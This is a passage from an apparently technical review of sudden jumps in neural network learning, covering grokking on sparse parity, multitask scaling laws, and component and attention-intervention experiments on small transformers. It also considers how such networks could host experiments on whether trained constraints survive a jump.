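Changing only the batch size is especially attractive because both runs can start from identical weights. An experimenter would first need to check that small batches bring back a clear plateau. The runs would also differ in how many examples they had seen and how noisy their updates were, so the experimenter could not be certain what caused any difference between them. If the explanation above is right, the gradual run would rely more on its output layer. A constraint stored in the first layer might then survive in that run only because the layer had changed less.

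### Grokking on a limited training set

The results so far come from online training, but Barak and colleagues also trained ReLU networks with 100 hidden neurons repeatedly on a fixed set of examples. Accuracy on new strings rose along with accuracy on the training strings when the set was large. The networks never learned the parity when the set was very small, and they showed grokking at sizes in between.

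Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. More weight decay let the networks learn from smaller training sets, but too much prevented them from learning at all.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied what changes inside a network during grokking. They trained a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples, with n = 40 and k = 3. About two dozen examples would be enough to identify the three relevant bits, but the network first fits the training data in another way because that is easier for gradient descent.

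To find which neurons the network's predictions depended on, Merrill and colleagues removed neurons one at a time, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights, as long as the predictions stayed the same. Before the jump, the predictions depended on a large part of the network. Afterwards, they depended on only 6 neurons in three of the five runs and 8 in the other two.

These numbers suggest how the network computes the answer. Three relevant entries have eight possible patterns, and a network can use one neuron to detect each. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a version with six neurons. Four are enough in principle. If X is the sum of the three relevant entries and one neuron always outputs 1, the correct answer is

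1 + 2·ReLU(X − 1) − ReLU(X + 1) − ReLU(−X − 1).

None of their networks found this solution. They inferred the method from the neuron counts and did not trace the computation itself.

For most of training, the neurons in the final small group had weights about as large as those of the other neurons. Shortly before the jump, their weights began to grow quickly while the others decayed. Neither this growth nor the shrinking number of active neurons gives much warning. Merrill and colleagues think the growth probably causes the jump, but they did not test this by intervening on the growth.

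If a network stored a trained constraint in the neurons that first fit the training data, weight decay would weaken the constraint as it shrank those neurons.

### Learning the representation and the readout

A more recent study, *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026), found earlier signs of progress. It divided each network into a representation, which is the activations just before the final layer, and a readout, which is the final layer that turns them into an answer. The study covered the same parity task, with n = 40 and k = 3, along with modular addition and the composition of permutations.

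To judge the representation without relying on the readout, they measured how easily a flat boundary could separate the strings with different answers. They projected the activations onto randomly chosen directions and found the smallest number that left the groups separable at least half the time. A lower number means that the groups are further apart and that this separation should carry over to new data.

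This number fell gradually throughout training. Depending on the task and architecture, about 20% to 80% of the total fall on training inputs, and about 5% to 50% on test inputs, came before accuracy on new data began to rise. So the representation improved during the plateau, although in some cases nearly all the improvement on test inputs came during or after the jump.

Chou and colleagues found that the activations would guide updates of the readout better on training inputs than on test inputs. The gap was largest after the network had fitted its training set but before the jump began, and it shrank as the network began to succeed on new data. It was much smaller in comparable networks that did not show grokking. On this account, the readout quickly reaches a solution that works for the training set, but the network generalises only after the representation has formed, which takes longer.

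The two studies are compatible because they measured different things: Merrill and colleagues measured the size of the weights, and Chou and colleagues measured how the activations were arranged. Neurons could turn towards the relevant entries before they grow, much as the directions in a deep linear network settle before the strengths of its modes become noticeable. Neither study tested this directly.

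Chou and colleagues also give a reason to be careful about unusual training recipes. In a well-known example of grokking on handwritten digits, earlier researchers started the network with very large weights and trained it on only 1,000 images. Its representation got worse early in training, and the late rise in accuracy was partly a recovery from that damage. With standard starting weights and more data, the delay disappeared. A jump produced this way would be a poor model of a network acquiring a new ability.

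The delay on sparse parity depends on the training method too. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, rescaled each update to have equal speed along all its principal directions, and the network succeeded on new data much sooner. In the simplified linear model they used to explain this, ordinary gradient descent from large starting weights has a plateau of length about 1/ε, where ε is the variance of a slowly learned feature. Equalising the speeds removes the dependence on ε. Like Muon in deep linear networks, the method might provide a control run without a delay, but it could also change the solution the network learns.

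Other interventions act on the neurons themselves. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, added seven mechanisms to a network and removed them in turn. Regulating each neuron's activity helped generalisation the most, followed by making the connections sparser. This fits with the experiments by Merrill and colleagues, in which a small group of neurons was important.

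### Many jumps in a smooth curve

A large network's overall loss can fall smoothly even if the network learns each of its many skills suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version of sparse parity, called multitask sparse parity, to study this. The input combines a row of control bits with a random string. Exactly one control bit is on, and which one is on determines the task. Each task has its own set of relevant entries in the random string.

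The frequency of task i is proportional to i^(−(α+1)), so later tasks are rarer, and a larger α makes them rarer still. Michaud and colleagues used 500 tasks, with n = 100, k = 3 and α = 0.4, and batches of 20,000 examples. An average batch contains about 6,900 examples of the first task, 275 of the tenth, 11 of the hundredth and one of the last.

The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, generally sooner for the more common tasks. The average loss across all tasks fell smoothly, roughly as a power of the number of training steps. Similar power laws describe how a language model's loss falls with more data, parameters or training.

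The power law follows from the task frequencies. If each task takes the same number of examples to learn, the time needed is inversely proportional to the task's frequency, so task i takes a time proportional to i^(α+1). After t steps, the network has learned roughly the first t^(1/(α+1)) tasks. The remaining loss comes from the rarer tasks, whose frequencies add up to a total proportional to t^(−α/(α+1)). For α = 0.4, ten times as many steps reduce the remaining loss by a factor of about 1.9, as long as many tasks are left to learn.

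The exact exponents are less certain than this suggests. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) repeated the experiment with different settings of Adam and found that the exponents changed. With the settings that worked best, the exponents tended to fall between the values predicted by Michaud and colleagues and those predicted by a rival model.

### A solvable model of several skills

Michaud and colleagues assumed that networks learn each skill suddenly. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) used a simple model to derive how each jump unfolds. Their model starts with the correct parity function for every task, so it only has to learn how strongly to use each one. The strength of a skill is the product of two weights, like the strength of a mode in a two-layer linear network.

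Only one task is active in any example, so the skills do not interfere with one another. If the full strength of each skill is 1, the strength of skill i after t steps is

r(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/r₀ − 1)e^(−2ηcpᵢt)),

where r₀ is the starting strength, η is the learning rate and pᵢ is the share of examples that use the skill. This is the same logistic curve as in a deep linear network, except that the frequency of the skill now sets its speed.

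The constant c corrects for the model leaving out how a real network discovers which entries are relevant, which takes longer than adjusting the strength of a function it already has. Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a single skill, found that c = 1/22 gave a good fit, and then used this value to predict how a network would learn five skills.

For example, with five skills, α = 0.6, a starting strength of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.1, the formula gives these times.

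| Skill | Share of examples | Steps to half strength | Steps from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.3% | 1,280 | 820 |
| 2 | 19.6% | 3,890 | 2,470 |
| 3 | 10.2% | 7,430 | 4,730 |
| 4 | 6.4% | 11,780 | 7,500 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 16,830 | 10,710 |

The second skill takes about three times as long as the first, because 2^1.6 ≈ 3.03. The later rises overlap, since the fourth skill passes 10% near step 8,030, before the third reaches 90% at about step 9,800. Each new skill reduces the loss by less than the one before, so the total loss curve looks smoother as the number of skills grows.

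In Nam and colleagues' experiments with α = 0.6, n = 32 and k = 3, the five skills began to emerge at about the predicted times. They took longer than predicted to reach full strength because a real network spreads each skill over several neurons, some of which learn more slowly. Nam and colleagues also trained a transformer with α = 0.9, and its skills emerged at times proportional to i^(α+1), as the model predicts.

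Nam and colleagues fitted similar constants for limited data and limited width. A network needed about 800 examples of a skill to learn it and about four hidden neurons to represent it. Four is also the size of the smallest network that Merrill and colleagues constructed, though they never saw it arise in training. The networks they trained had a thousand neurons, so there was less need for a solution that used only a few. Nam and colleagues estimated the figure of four from the overall fit, without examining individual neurons.

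Once the first skill's emergence has been measured, the model predicts when later skills will emerge, so multitask parity is easier to schedule than a single parity. The model does not explain how the network finds the relevant entries, because c stands in for that process. Changing n or k would presumably require a new value of c.

### Skills that depend on one another

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 64 parity tasks with k = 2 and unequal frequencies. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop for the median task, so averaging can hide how suddenly a network learns individual tasks.

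Averaging over many tasks can make sudden learning look gradual, just as a harsh score can make gradual learning look sudden. A smooth loss curve for a language model is therefore weak evidence that its abilities arrive gradually, but it is not evidence of hidden jumps either. Michaud and colleagues examined language models of different sizes and found that the loss on some words fell abruptly at one size, but the loss on most words improved at several sizes.

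Minniti and colleagues also built 32 tasks that share a component. Each task combined its own parity with a parity common to all of them using NAND, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. If a network has learned only the task's own parity, it can predict the answer when that parity is 0, because the answer must be 1. When that parity is 1, the answer depends on the shared parity, and the network can do no better than chance, which gives a loss of one bit. Each case occurs half the time, so the average loss is half a bit. In the task they highlight, the loss paused near this value and dropped again when the network learned the shared parity.

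This is a small version of the scenario Krakovna and colleagues suggested for an abrupt transition, in which one missing skill limits many others. But a network does not always build on the shared skill. In a related experiment, Minniti and colleagues varied how often the composite tasks appeared relative to the simpler ones they were built from. When the two were about equally common, the network learned the simpler tasks first. When the composite tasks were five times as common, it learned most of the composite tasks first, apparently by a more direct route.

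## Component tests on transformers that complete matrices

In a parity network, researchers can follow learning by watching the weights on a few relevant inputs. A transformer has several kinds of component that do different jobs, so explaining its sudden improvement means finding out which of them changed. To do this for a small transformer that learns matrix completion, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, altered its components before and after the improvement and measured how the output changed.

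### Completing a matrix by hand

Matrix completion means filling in the hidden entries of a matrix known to have low rank. In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of a single row. Gopalani and colleagues use a 3 × 3 example in their slides:

| Row | Input | Correct completion | Copying, with zeros for hidden entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, ?, 3 | 1, −2, 3 | 1, 0, 3 |
| 2 | 1, −2, ? | 1, −2, 3 | 1, −2, 0 |
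| 3 | −2, 4, ? | −2, 4, −6 | −2, 4, 0 |

The first two rows both begin with 1, so they must be identical. The hidden entry in row 1 is therefore −2, and the hidden entry in row 2 is 3. Row 3 begins with −2, so it is −2 times row 1 and must end in −6. In a matrix of rank two, each row is a mixture of two underlying rows, so a solver needs at least two visible entries in a row to work out the mixture.

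Gradient descent can complete a single matrix by fitting a product of smaller matrices to its visible entries. The deep linear network that Jacot and colleagues trained did this in stages, and its weights ended up storing that matrix. The transformer in this section receives new matrices at every step, so its weights have to hold a procedure that works on any matrix of the right kind.

### The training run

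Gopalani and colleagues used BERT, a type of transformer originally designed to fill in missing words. Their version had four layers and eight attention heads per layer. It received a 7 × 7 matrix as a sequence of 49 tokens, one for each entry, with values rounded to two decimals and a mask token in place of each hidden entry. The input did not mark where rows ended. The network learned a vector for each possible value (the token embeddings) and one for each position (the positional embeddings).

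Each layer also contains an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions.

The researchers made each matrix by multiplying a 7 × 2 matrix by a 2 × 7 matrix, both with random entries between −1 and 1, so the product had rank two. They hid each entry with a probability of 30% and trained on 256 new matrices at every step for 50,000 steps. The loss was the mean squared error over all 49 entries, and they also tracked the errors on visible and hidden entries separately.

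The average square of an entry in these matrices is 2/9, so a network that copies the visible entries and outputs zero for the rest has an error of about 0.222 on hidden entries and a loss of about 0.067. The actual loss stayed close to 0.067 during the plateau, dropped sharply at around step 15,000 and ended near 0.004. It could not have reached zero, because about one matrix in 20 has a row or column with fewer than two visible entries, and no method can complete those exactly.

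### Copying during the plateau

Gopalani and colleagues tested whether the network was copying during the plateau by replacing the mask token with the token for another number, such as 0.44. A network that copies should output 0.44 at the hidden positions. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the network's outputs at those positions and the values expected from copying.

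| Training step | Mask token, expected output 0 | Token for 0.44 | Token for −0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| 4,000 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| 14,000 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The results were similar for matrices of unrelated random numbers, which have no low-rank structure, so the network was not using that structure.

Its copying also became more precise as the jump approached. At step 14,000, its outputs for hidden entries were closer to zero than at either earlier check. The outputs therefore did not indicate that the jump was coming, and any progress towards completing matrices before it must have been inside the network.

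### Flattening, swapping and shuffling

Other tests changed the network itself. Flattening makes every attention head attend equally to all 49 positions, which removes any selection it had learned. Swapping replaces the attention weights with those from another stage of training. Shuffling randomly reassigns the positional embeddings among the positions. The table gives average errors over 256 matrices.

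| Network | Change | Error on visible entries | Error on hidden entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4,000 | None | 0.00034 | 0.2236 |
| Step 4,000 | Flattened attention | 0.00032 | 0.2236 |
| Step 4,000 | Attention weights from step 50,000 | 0.005 | 0.2246 |
| Step 50,000 | None | 0.00009 | 0.0128 |
| Step 50,000 | Flattened attention | 0.0037 | 0.2183 |
| Step 50,000 | Attention weights from step 4,000 | 0.00095 | Not given |
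| Step 50,000 | Shuffled positions | 0.00024 | 0.5687 |

At step 4,000, flattening the attention made almost no difference, so the network's outputs barely depended on where its heads attended. At step 50,000, the same change raised the error on hidden entries almost to its plateau level, while the error on visible entries stayed small. The final network still copies the visible entries and uses attention to compute the hidden ones.

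Shuffling the positions also did little harm to copying, but it raised the error on hidden entries to about 2.5 times that of always answering zero. The network still computed answers, but it used the wrong entries to do so.

Copying survived the jump. This is weak evidence about trained constraints, though, because the loss rewarded accurate copying throughout.

The swap into the early network is harder to interpret. Gopalani and colleagues take it as further evidence that attention has little effect at that stage, but the flattening test had already shown this. The swap also shows that the final attention weights do not work inside an early network. One likely reason is that attention weights pick out positions by their embeddings, and the positional embeddings at step 4,000 were still very different from the final ones. The result therefore doesn't rule out attention as the main thing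 the network still had to learn.

A more recent experiment on language models avoids this problem by copying attention patterns instead of weights. A pattern directly specifies which positions a head reads from, so it doesn't depend on the embeddings. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open language models with saved checkpoints. They copied the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that could do a task, such as continuing a repeated sequence, into the checkpoint just before it. Copying the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest individual effects recovered most of the missing performance.

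The Pythia experiment also used neighbouring checkpoints, whereas the matrix-completion checkpoints were 46,000 steps apart. Copying patterns between neighbouring matrix-completion checkpoints on either side of the jump would be a fairer test of whether the rest of the network was ready.

### Activation patching

Flattening can put a network in a state that never arises in ordinary use. Gopalani and colleagues therefore also used activation patching, which inserts activations from one input while the network processes another. They ran the final network on a matrix X and saved the output of every attention head. They then ran it on −X, which reverses every sign in X, and inserted the saved outputs. At the hidden positions, the network's answers had an error of 0.014 measured against X and 0.81 measured against −X.

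The researchers conclude correctly that attention causes the answers for hidden entries, but the design of a transformer guarantees this result. A hidden position starts with the same mask token and positional embedding in both runs, and everything else that reaches it comes through attention. If every attention output is replaced with the one from the run on X, the network has to give the same answer at that position as it gave for X. Patching a few heads at a time would reveal more, because the design doesn't determine the result of that test in advance.

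### What the attention heads do

After the jump, many heads had attention patterns that made sense for the task. Row heads attended to entries in the same row as the one being processed, column heads to entries in the same column, and identity heads to the entry itself.

These patterns were averages over many random arrangements of hidden entries. To see how the heads respond to missing data, the researchers also fixed the arrangement, for instance by hiding all but one entry in certain rows. They sorted 23 of the 32 heads into five groups and flattened the patterns in each group separately.

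| Group | Heads | Where they mainly attend | Error on hidden entries before flattening | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-ignoring | 9 | Visible entries only | 0.014 | 0.189 |
| Input-processing | 6 | The middle row and a few other entries, whatever is hidden | 0.016 | 0.104 |
| Longest-column | 3 | The column with the longest unbroken run of visible entries | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| Observed-copy | 2 | The entry itself, except in mostly hidden rows | 0.015 | 0.026 |
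| Masked-row | 3 | The only visible entry in a mostly hidden row | 0.012 | 0.025 |

The attention heads that ignore masked entries mattered most, which fits the idea that the network combines visible entries from suitable rows and columns. But these heads also form the largest group, so the comparison overstates each head's importance.

The six input-processing heads are less well understood. All are in the first layer, and their attention patterns hardly change with the input. Gopalani and colleagues suggest that these heads prepare the embeddings for later layers. Flattening them did far more damage than flattening the heads with the clearest roles, so a large part of the computation depends on them. But damage in the first layer also affects every later layer, which makes it hard to tell what these heads contribute directly.

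A version of the network with 12 layers and one head per layer, instead of eight, reached a similar loss with similar attention patterns. This version might be easier to analyse because each layer has only one pattern to explain.

### A comparison with a classical algorithm

The network might have rediscovered a known method. The standard candidate is nuclear norm minimisation, which finds the completion whose singular values have the smallest sum. This sum is a convenient substitute for the rank, which is computationally hard to minimise.

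Minimising the nuclear norm instead of the rank can give the wrong completion for small matrices. In a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, ?), only filling in 4 gives rank one, with a single nonzero singular value of 5. Filling in 1 gives singular values of 3 and 1, whose sum of 4 is the smallest possible, so nuclear norm minimisation returns 1 instead of 4.

Gopalani and colleagues found that their network was more accurate than nuclear norm minimisation and that its completions had larger nuclear norms. They also tried a version of the algorithm that allows small errors on visible entries. At its best setting, this version's error on hidden entries was about 0.040, roughly three times the network's, so the network was not using either version of the algorithm.

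This rules out only nuclear norm minimisation, which doesn't use information about what typical entries look like. The network could learn this information because it had trained on 12.8 million matrices from the same distribution. On matrices with a different rank or number of rows, the network did about as well as nuclear norm minimisation. Changing the number of columns hurt its performance more, probably because its positional embeddings encode which column an entry is in.

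### Which components learn slowly

The embeddings changed at different times, and the token embeddings became arranged by sign and size well before the jump. Copying requires this arrangement, and so does completion, because the network cannot calculate with numbers until it has learned what their tokens mean. The arrangement is a kind of hidden progress, but a researcher could not use it to predict when the jump would come because it was nearly finished long before.

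The positional embeddings had no visible structure until after the jump. From about step 20,000, positions in the same column formed clusters in a two-dimensional plot. The heads could have started using the embeddings before the clusters appeared, because even random vectors distinguish one position from another.

In another experiment, Gopalani and colleagues reset one kind of component to random weights and retrained only that kind, with the rest frozen at their final values.

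| Component trained alone | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|
| MLPs | Fell without a plateau |
| Token embeddings | Fell without a plateau |
| Attention layers | Plateau, then a drop before step 15,000 |
| Positional embeddings | Plateau, then a drop just before step 40,000 |

Attention layers plateau even when every other component is already in its final state, so the need for those components to improve first cannot fully explain the delay.

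Surprisingly, the positional embeddings took more than twice as long to train alone as the whole network did. I suspect the frozen heads work only with the code for positions they were trained with, whereas in an ordinary run the heads and embeddings can adapt to each other. If so, the 40,000 steps measure how hard it is to rediscover that code, and they don't show that an ordinary network learns positions last.

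Evidence from a second architecture also links the sudden drop in loss to attention. Gopalani and colleagues trained a two-layer GPT, a transformer that reads the incomplete matrix and then writes out the full one entry by entry. Its loss dropped suddenly when it learned to copy the visible entries, but it never completed the hidden ones well. BERT can copy without attention because it produces each answer at the same position as the corresponding input, whereas GPT needs attention to find the matching position earlier in the sequence. In both networks, the drop came when the network learned the first part of the task that required selective attention.

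### Larger matrices and higher ranks

The jump also occurred when the researchers changed the network or the data. Increasing the depth from four layers to six made the jump happen earlier, but adding further layers made little difference. Networks with internal vectors of 64 numbers were too small to complete the matrices accurately, and those with 128 did worse than wider ones.

For 10 × 10 matrices, Gopalani and colleagues used a network with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer and trained it separately on each rank. The jump came at different times for different ranks. The final loss was roughly 0.00002 for rank one and rose tenfold with each increase in rank, to about 0.002 for rank three. At that rate, the loss would be about 0.02 for rank four, and the network did fail to complete those matrices accurately.

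The failure may be due more to the data than to the network. An n × n matrix of rank r is determined by r(2n − r) independent numbers. With n = 10, this is 51 for rank three and 64 for rank four. If the researchers again hid 30% of the entries, about 70 were visible, only about six more than the number of unknowns at rank four. An experimenter who wants a harder task would do better to increase the size of the matrix along with its rank.

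The largest matrices in these experiments were 15 × 15, and Gopalani and colleagues expected that larger ones would require changes to the method. Each attention head compares each of the n² entries with all n² entries, so the number of comparisons grows as n⁴, from 2,401 for a 7 × 7 matrix to 50,625 for a 15 × 15 one.

Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues avoid most of this work with MatrixFormer, a transformer of about 78 million parameters that attends along rows and columns separately (*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, 2026). They trained it only on artificial matrices, and it completes real tables such as film ratings without further training. It is much too large to be a convenient host network, but it helps with a question about what these networks represent internally.

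### How much of the algorithm is known

Gopalani and colleagues used linear probes to look for intermediate steps in the calculation. A linear probe is a simple formula fitted to predict a quantity from a network's activations. In a 12-layer network, the activations for an entry contained more information about the visible entries in its row at layers three and four than at other layers. Predictions of the hidden values improved with depth, which suggests that the network refines its answer layer by layer.

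A probe for the matrix's main singular vector failed, but this doesn't rule out that the network breaks a matrix down into its underlying factors. A singular vector and its negative are equally valid, so the probe may have failed because it was trained to predict an arbitrary sign.

Saha and colleagues had more success with MatrixFormer, which has extra tokens that collect information about each row and column. They fitted a separate probe for each matrix on seven eighths of its rows and tested it on the rest. For matrices whose rank was 1/64 of their size, the probes explained 99% of the variation in the underlying row factors. Fitting each matrix separately avoids the problem of arbitrary signs, but it needs far more than seven rows. A transformer can therefore learn to represent the factors, although MatrixFormer's design encourages this and the small BERT may work differently.

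Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) recovered the whole algorithm learned by a simpler kind of transformer. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, they trained networks with linear attention and no MLPs to fill in a hidden corner block of a low-rank matrix. They simplified the trained weights step by step, checking that performance held up. In the basic version, one head per layer was enough, and three numbers described everything that varied between layers.

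The extracted algorithm is an iterative method related to a classical technique for inverting matrices. Each layer updates the hidden block while shrinking the large singular values of the visible block more than the small ones, which makes them more alike. The mean squared difference between this algorithm and the real network was less than 0.0006 at every layer.

The tests on BERT fall well short of this. They identify which components matter and what some heads attend to, but they don't provide enough detail to write down the calculation and predict the network's answers. This is partly because BERT's task is harder. The hidden entries can be anywhere in the matrix, and BERT has to learn the numerical meaning of its input tokens. Linear transformers might make better host networks if their loss also has a clear jump on this task, but Lutz and colleagues did not set out to study whether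 it does.

### Predicting the time of the jump

No theorem predicts when the BERT network will jump. Gopalani and Hu, two of the researchers who first studied the network, returned to the general problem in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025). They point out that existing saddle-to-saddle theory for transformers assumes a restricted form of attention and starting weights close to zero, and they leave open why attention is slow to learn.

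Simplified models make timing easier to study. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, d'Angelo and colleagues (2025) define the length of the plateau in a toy attention model as the time until the test loss falls to a fifth of its starting value. That definition would need adjusting for BERT, because copying lowers the total loss long before the jump. The error on hidden entries would be a better measure.

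Experimenters would therefore have to train the network to find out when the jump happens. Gopalani and colleagues report no error bars for their training runs, so a jump at step 15,000 may not be typical. In the Pythia models, Baherwani and colleagues found that the same ability appeared at very different times depending on the random seed, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. If runs from the same starting weights jump at nearly the same step, as they do in parity networks, one preliminary run for each set of starting weights would be enough to schedule an experiment.

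## Changing the attention pattern during the plateau

Most of the tests on BERT compared copies of the network from before and after its jump. These tests show which components the finished network depends on, but a component can matter at the end without having caused the delay. Gopalani and Hu looked for the cause by altering smaller transformers during training and checking whether the jump came sooner or later.

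### Adding neighbouring numbers

Their main task is the moving-window sum. The network reads 16 random numbers between 1 and 16, then a separator, and writes 16 answers. The first answer copies the first number. Each later answer is the sum, modulo 17, of the number in the same position and the number before it, so 17 becomes 0 and 18 becomes 1. Here is a version with only four numbers.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
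|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 5 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| Sum | 5 | 5 + 14 = 19 | 14 + 9 = 23 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Answer | 5 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

To write the third answer, the network has to read 14 and 9 and ignore everything else.

The network has one layer with a single attention head, followed by an MLP. The head scores each pair of positions by multiplying a query from the position receiving information by a key from the position that might supply it. It uses linear attention, which leaves out softmax, the step that turns the scores into proportions, so some scores can be negative. Gopalani and Hu chose linear attention because earlier research had argued that softmax can cause plateaus by making gradients vanish. Their network still had a plateau, so softmax cannot be the only cause, although a version with softmax stayed on its plateau longer.

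The network trained on 256 new sequences at every step. The loss barely moved between steps 50 and 150, then dropped suddenly as the accuracy rose sharply.

### Three signs of the plateau

During the plateau, the network already got the first answer right, which only requires copying. A network that did this and guessed the rest would score about 12%.

The other answers were mostly repetitions. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of answers that equal the next answer, which rose from a low level to about 0.8 in the first 50 steps. This repetition did not come from the training data. In correct sequences the share is about 0.06 because, after the first answer, neighbouring answers are equal only when the numbers two places apart are equal.

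The hidden states (the activations from which the final layer produces each answer) also became nearly parallel. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Averaged over all pairs of answer positions except the first, it rose to about 0.95, which corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees.

The last two signs are closely related because the network rescales each hidden state before the final layer. This removes differences in length, so states that point the same way produce nearly the same answer. The hidden states pointed in similar directions after the attention layer but not just before it. They also grew much longer there, which suggests attention was adding a large, almost identical contribution at every position.

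Two further tasks help to explain the repetition. In the prefix sum, each answer is the running total of all the numbers so far, modulo 17, and two neighbouring answers can never be equal. The network did not repeat neighbouring answers, but it still used only a few different ones, and the cosine similarity reached 0.8. In the other task, every answer is a copy of the first number. The network learned this with no plateau in the loss, and the cosine similarity rose to about 0.5 after a single training step. Repetitive sequences are therefore easy for a transformer to learn, which probably explains why it produces them first. The copying task also shows that similar hidden states do not always cause a plateau, because they hinder learning only when the answers need to differ.

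### Measuring progress in attention

The moving-window sum has a known best attention pattern. The first answer should use the first number, and every later answer should use the two numbers in its sum. Gopalani and Hu defined an attention progress measure as

(total size of the scores on the correct positions) / (total size of all the scores),

where size means that negative scores count as positive. If the two correct scores for an answer are 4 and −3 and the sizes of the others add up to 7, the measure for that answer is 7/14, or 0.5. Evenly spread attention would give less than 0.1 over the whole sequence.

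The measure rose from near 0 to about 0.8 over the run. It rose more gradually than the accuracy and had already risen noticeably before the loss fell. During the same part of the plateau, the repetition and the cosine similarity started to decline.

Computing the attention progress measure requires knowing the correct pattern, but counting repeated answers does not. The outputs of this network therefore gave some sign of the coming jump, unlike BERT's outputs on matrix completion. Gopalani and Hu did not test whether the decline in repetition could predict when a jump would occur.

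### Multiplying attention on the correct positions

The rise in the progress measure does not show that attention controls the length of the plateau. Other parts of the network were also changing, and one of them might have caused both the rise and the jump.

To test this, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention scores on the correct positions by a constant and left the other scores unchanged. They did this for every answer except the first, and kept doing it as training continued. The table shows how strong the intervention is for the ninth answer, when the network can read 25 tokens and two of them are correct. The middle column assumes that attention starts out evenly spread.

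| Multiplier | Share of attention on the two correct tokens | Effect when applied from the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7% | Much longer plateau |
| 0.5 | 4.2% | Much longer plateau |
| 1 | 8% | Ordinary run, with cosine similarity peaking near 0.95 |
| 10 | 47% | Faster learning, with cosine similarity peaking briefly near 0.6 |

With the smaller multipliers, the answers stayed repetitive throughout the longer plateau. Gopalani and Hu also introduced the multiplier of 10 at steps 25, 50 and 75. Each time, the cosine similarity fell immediately, then the repetition fell and the network learned the task.

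Changing the attention gives much better evidence than the progress measure alone. The experimenters chose when to make each change, so a hidden common cause cannot explain the effect on the plateau. Opposite changes to the attention also had opposite effects on the plateau.

However, the multiplier changes how much the network reads from the correct positions and also scales the part of the gradient that passes through them. The experiment does not separate these two effects, so a multiplier of 10 may work partly by making the attention weights learn faster.

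The intervention could be useful in a host network because it lets a researcher trigger the jump partway through a run. In a deep linear network, the starting weights set the time of the jump, so changing it requires a new run. With this intervention, two runs could share the same weights and data up to a chosen step and differ only after it. But the multiplier also makes every other position relatively less important. If a trained constraint depended on a warning token elsewhere in the sequence, multiplying the correct positions by 10 could leave the warning with too little attention to have an effect, and the constraint would fail for a reason unrelated to the jump.

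### Starting with finished parts

Gopalani and Hu also took parts from a fully trained network, froze them, and trained the remaining parts from random weights. The query and key weights determine which positions the head reads from, while the value and output weights determine what it passes on.

| Frozen at final values | Plateau when training the rest |
|---|---|
| Query and key weights, embeddings and the normalisation before attention | No significant plateau; cosine similarity reaches about 0.45 |
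| The same, plus value and output weights | No significant plateau; cosine similarity reaches about 0.15 |
| MLP | Yes |
| Embeddings and final layer | Yes |

The first two runs had to include the embeddings because queries and keys are calculated from them. Freezing the embeddings and the final layer but not the attention weights did not remove the plateau, which suggests that attention, rather than the embeddings alone, made the difference.

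The remaining parts can therefore learn quickly once the attention pattern is right. This is not very surprising, because the correct pattern already specifies which numbers to add. A parity network would also learn much faster if it were given the positions of the relevant entries. The experiments show that the difficulty is in finding the right positions, but not why finding them takes so long.

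The interventions also leave the role of the parallel hidden states unclear, because every intervention that shortened the plateau also made the hidden states less similar. The similarity might prolong the plateau, or it might only be a symptom of poor attention. An experiment that kept the hidden states apart without changing the attention could distinguish these possibilities, but Gopalani and Hu did not report one.

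### Why attention might learn slowly

Zhang and colleagues' theory of staged learning in linear self-attention offers one explanation, but it relies on very small starting weights. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) proposes another and proves it for a simple task. A transformer with one softmax attention head and a linear output layer must decide whether a string contains a particular symbol that is not specified in advance.

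At first, the output layer treats all symbols alike, so moving attention from one symbol to another does not change the answer, and the gradient on the attention weights is zero. The output layer has to learn something about the right symbol before attention can start to move towards it.

Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that a model can learn the task with one step of gradient descent on the output layer, then one on the attention weights, then further training of the output layer. Taking the attention step first fails for at least one choice of symbol, however long the output layer trains afterwards. When they trained both layers together with an alphabet of 50 symbols, the output layer again changed first. Attention began to shift towards the right symbol around step 31 and had nearly converged on it by step 127.

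They suggest that this could help explain abrupt learning in transformers generally. This explanation seems to conflict with the frozen-parts experiment, since a network that starts with a trained MLP or final layer should not have to wait for one. But in those runs, the value and output weights still started from random values, along with either the MLP or the final layer, so no run started with every part that processes the output of attention already trained. Retraining only the query and key weights, with every other part frozen, would test the explanation directly. If the plateau remained, waiting for the later parts could not be the full explanation.

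The order may also matter less in networks with several heads. Han and Ghoshdastidar used four heads on a harder task that requires spotting two symbols, and found that training only the attention weights worked about as well as starting with the output layer. They suggest that some heads may happen to favour a useful symbol from the start.

### The same result on other tasks

Gopalani and Hu found sudden learning on six other tasks, using networks with one or two layers.

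| Task | What the network must write | What it produces during the plateau |
|---|---|---|
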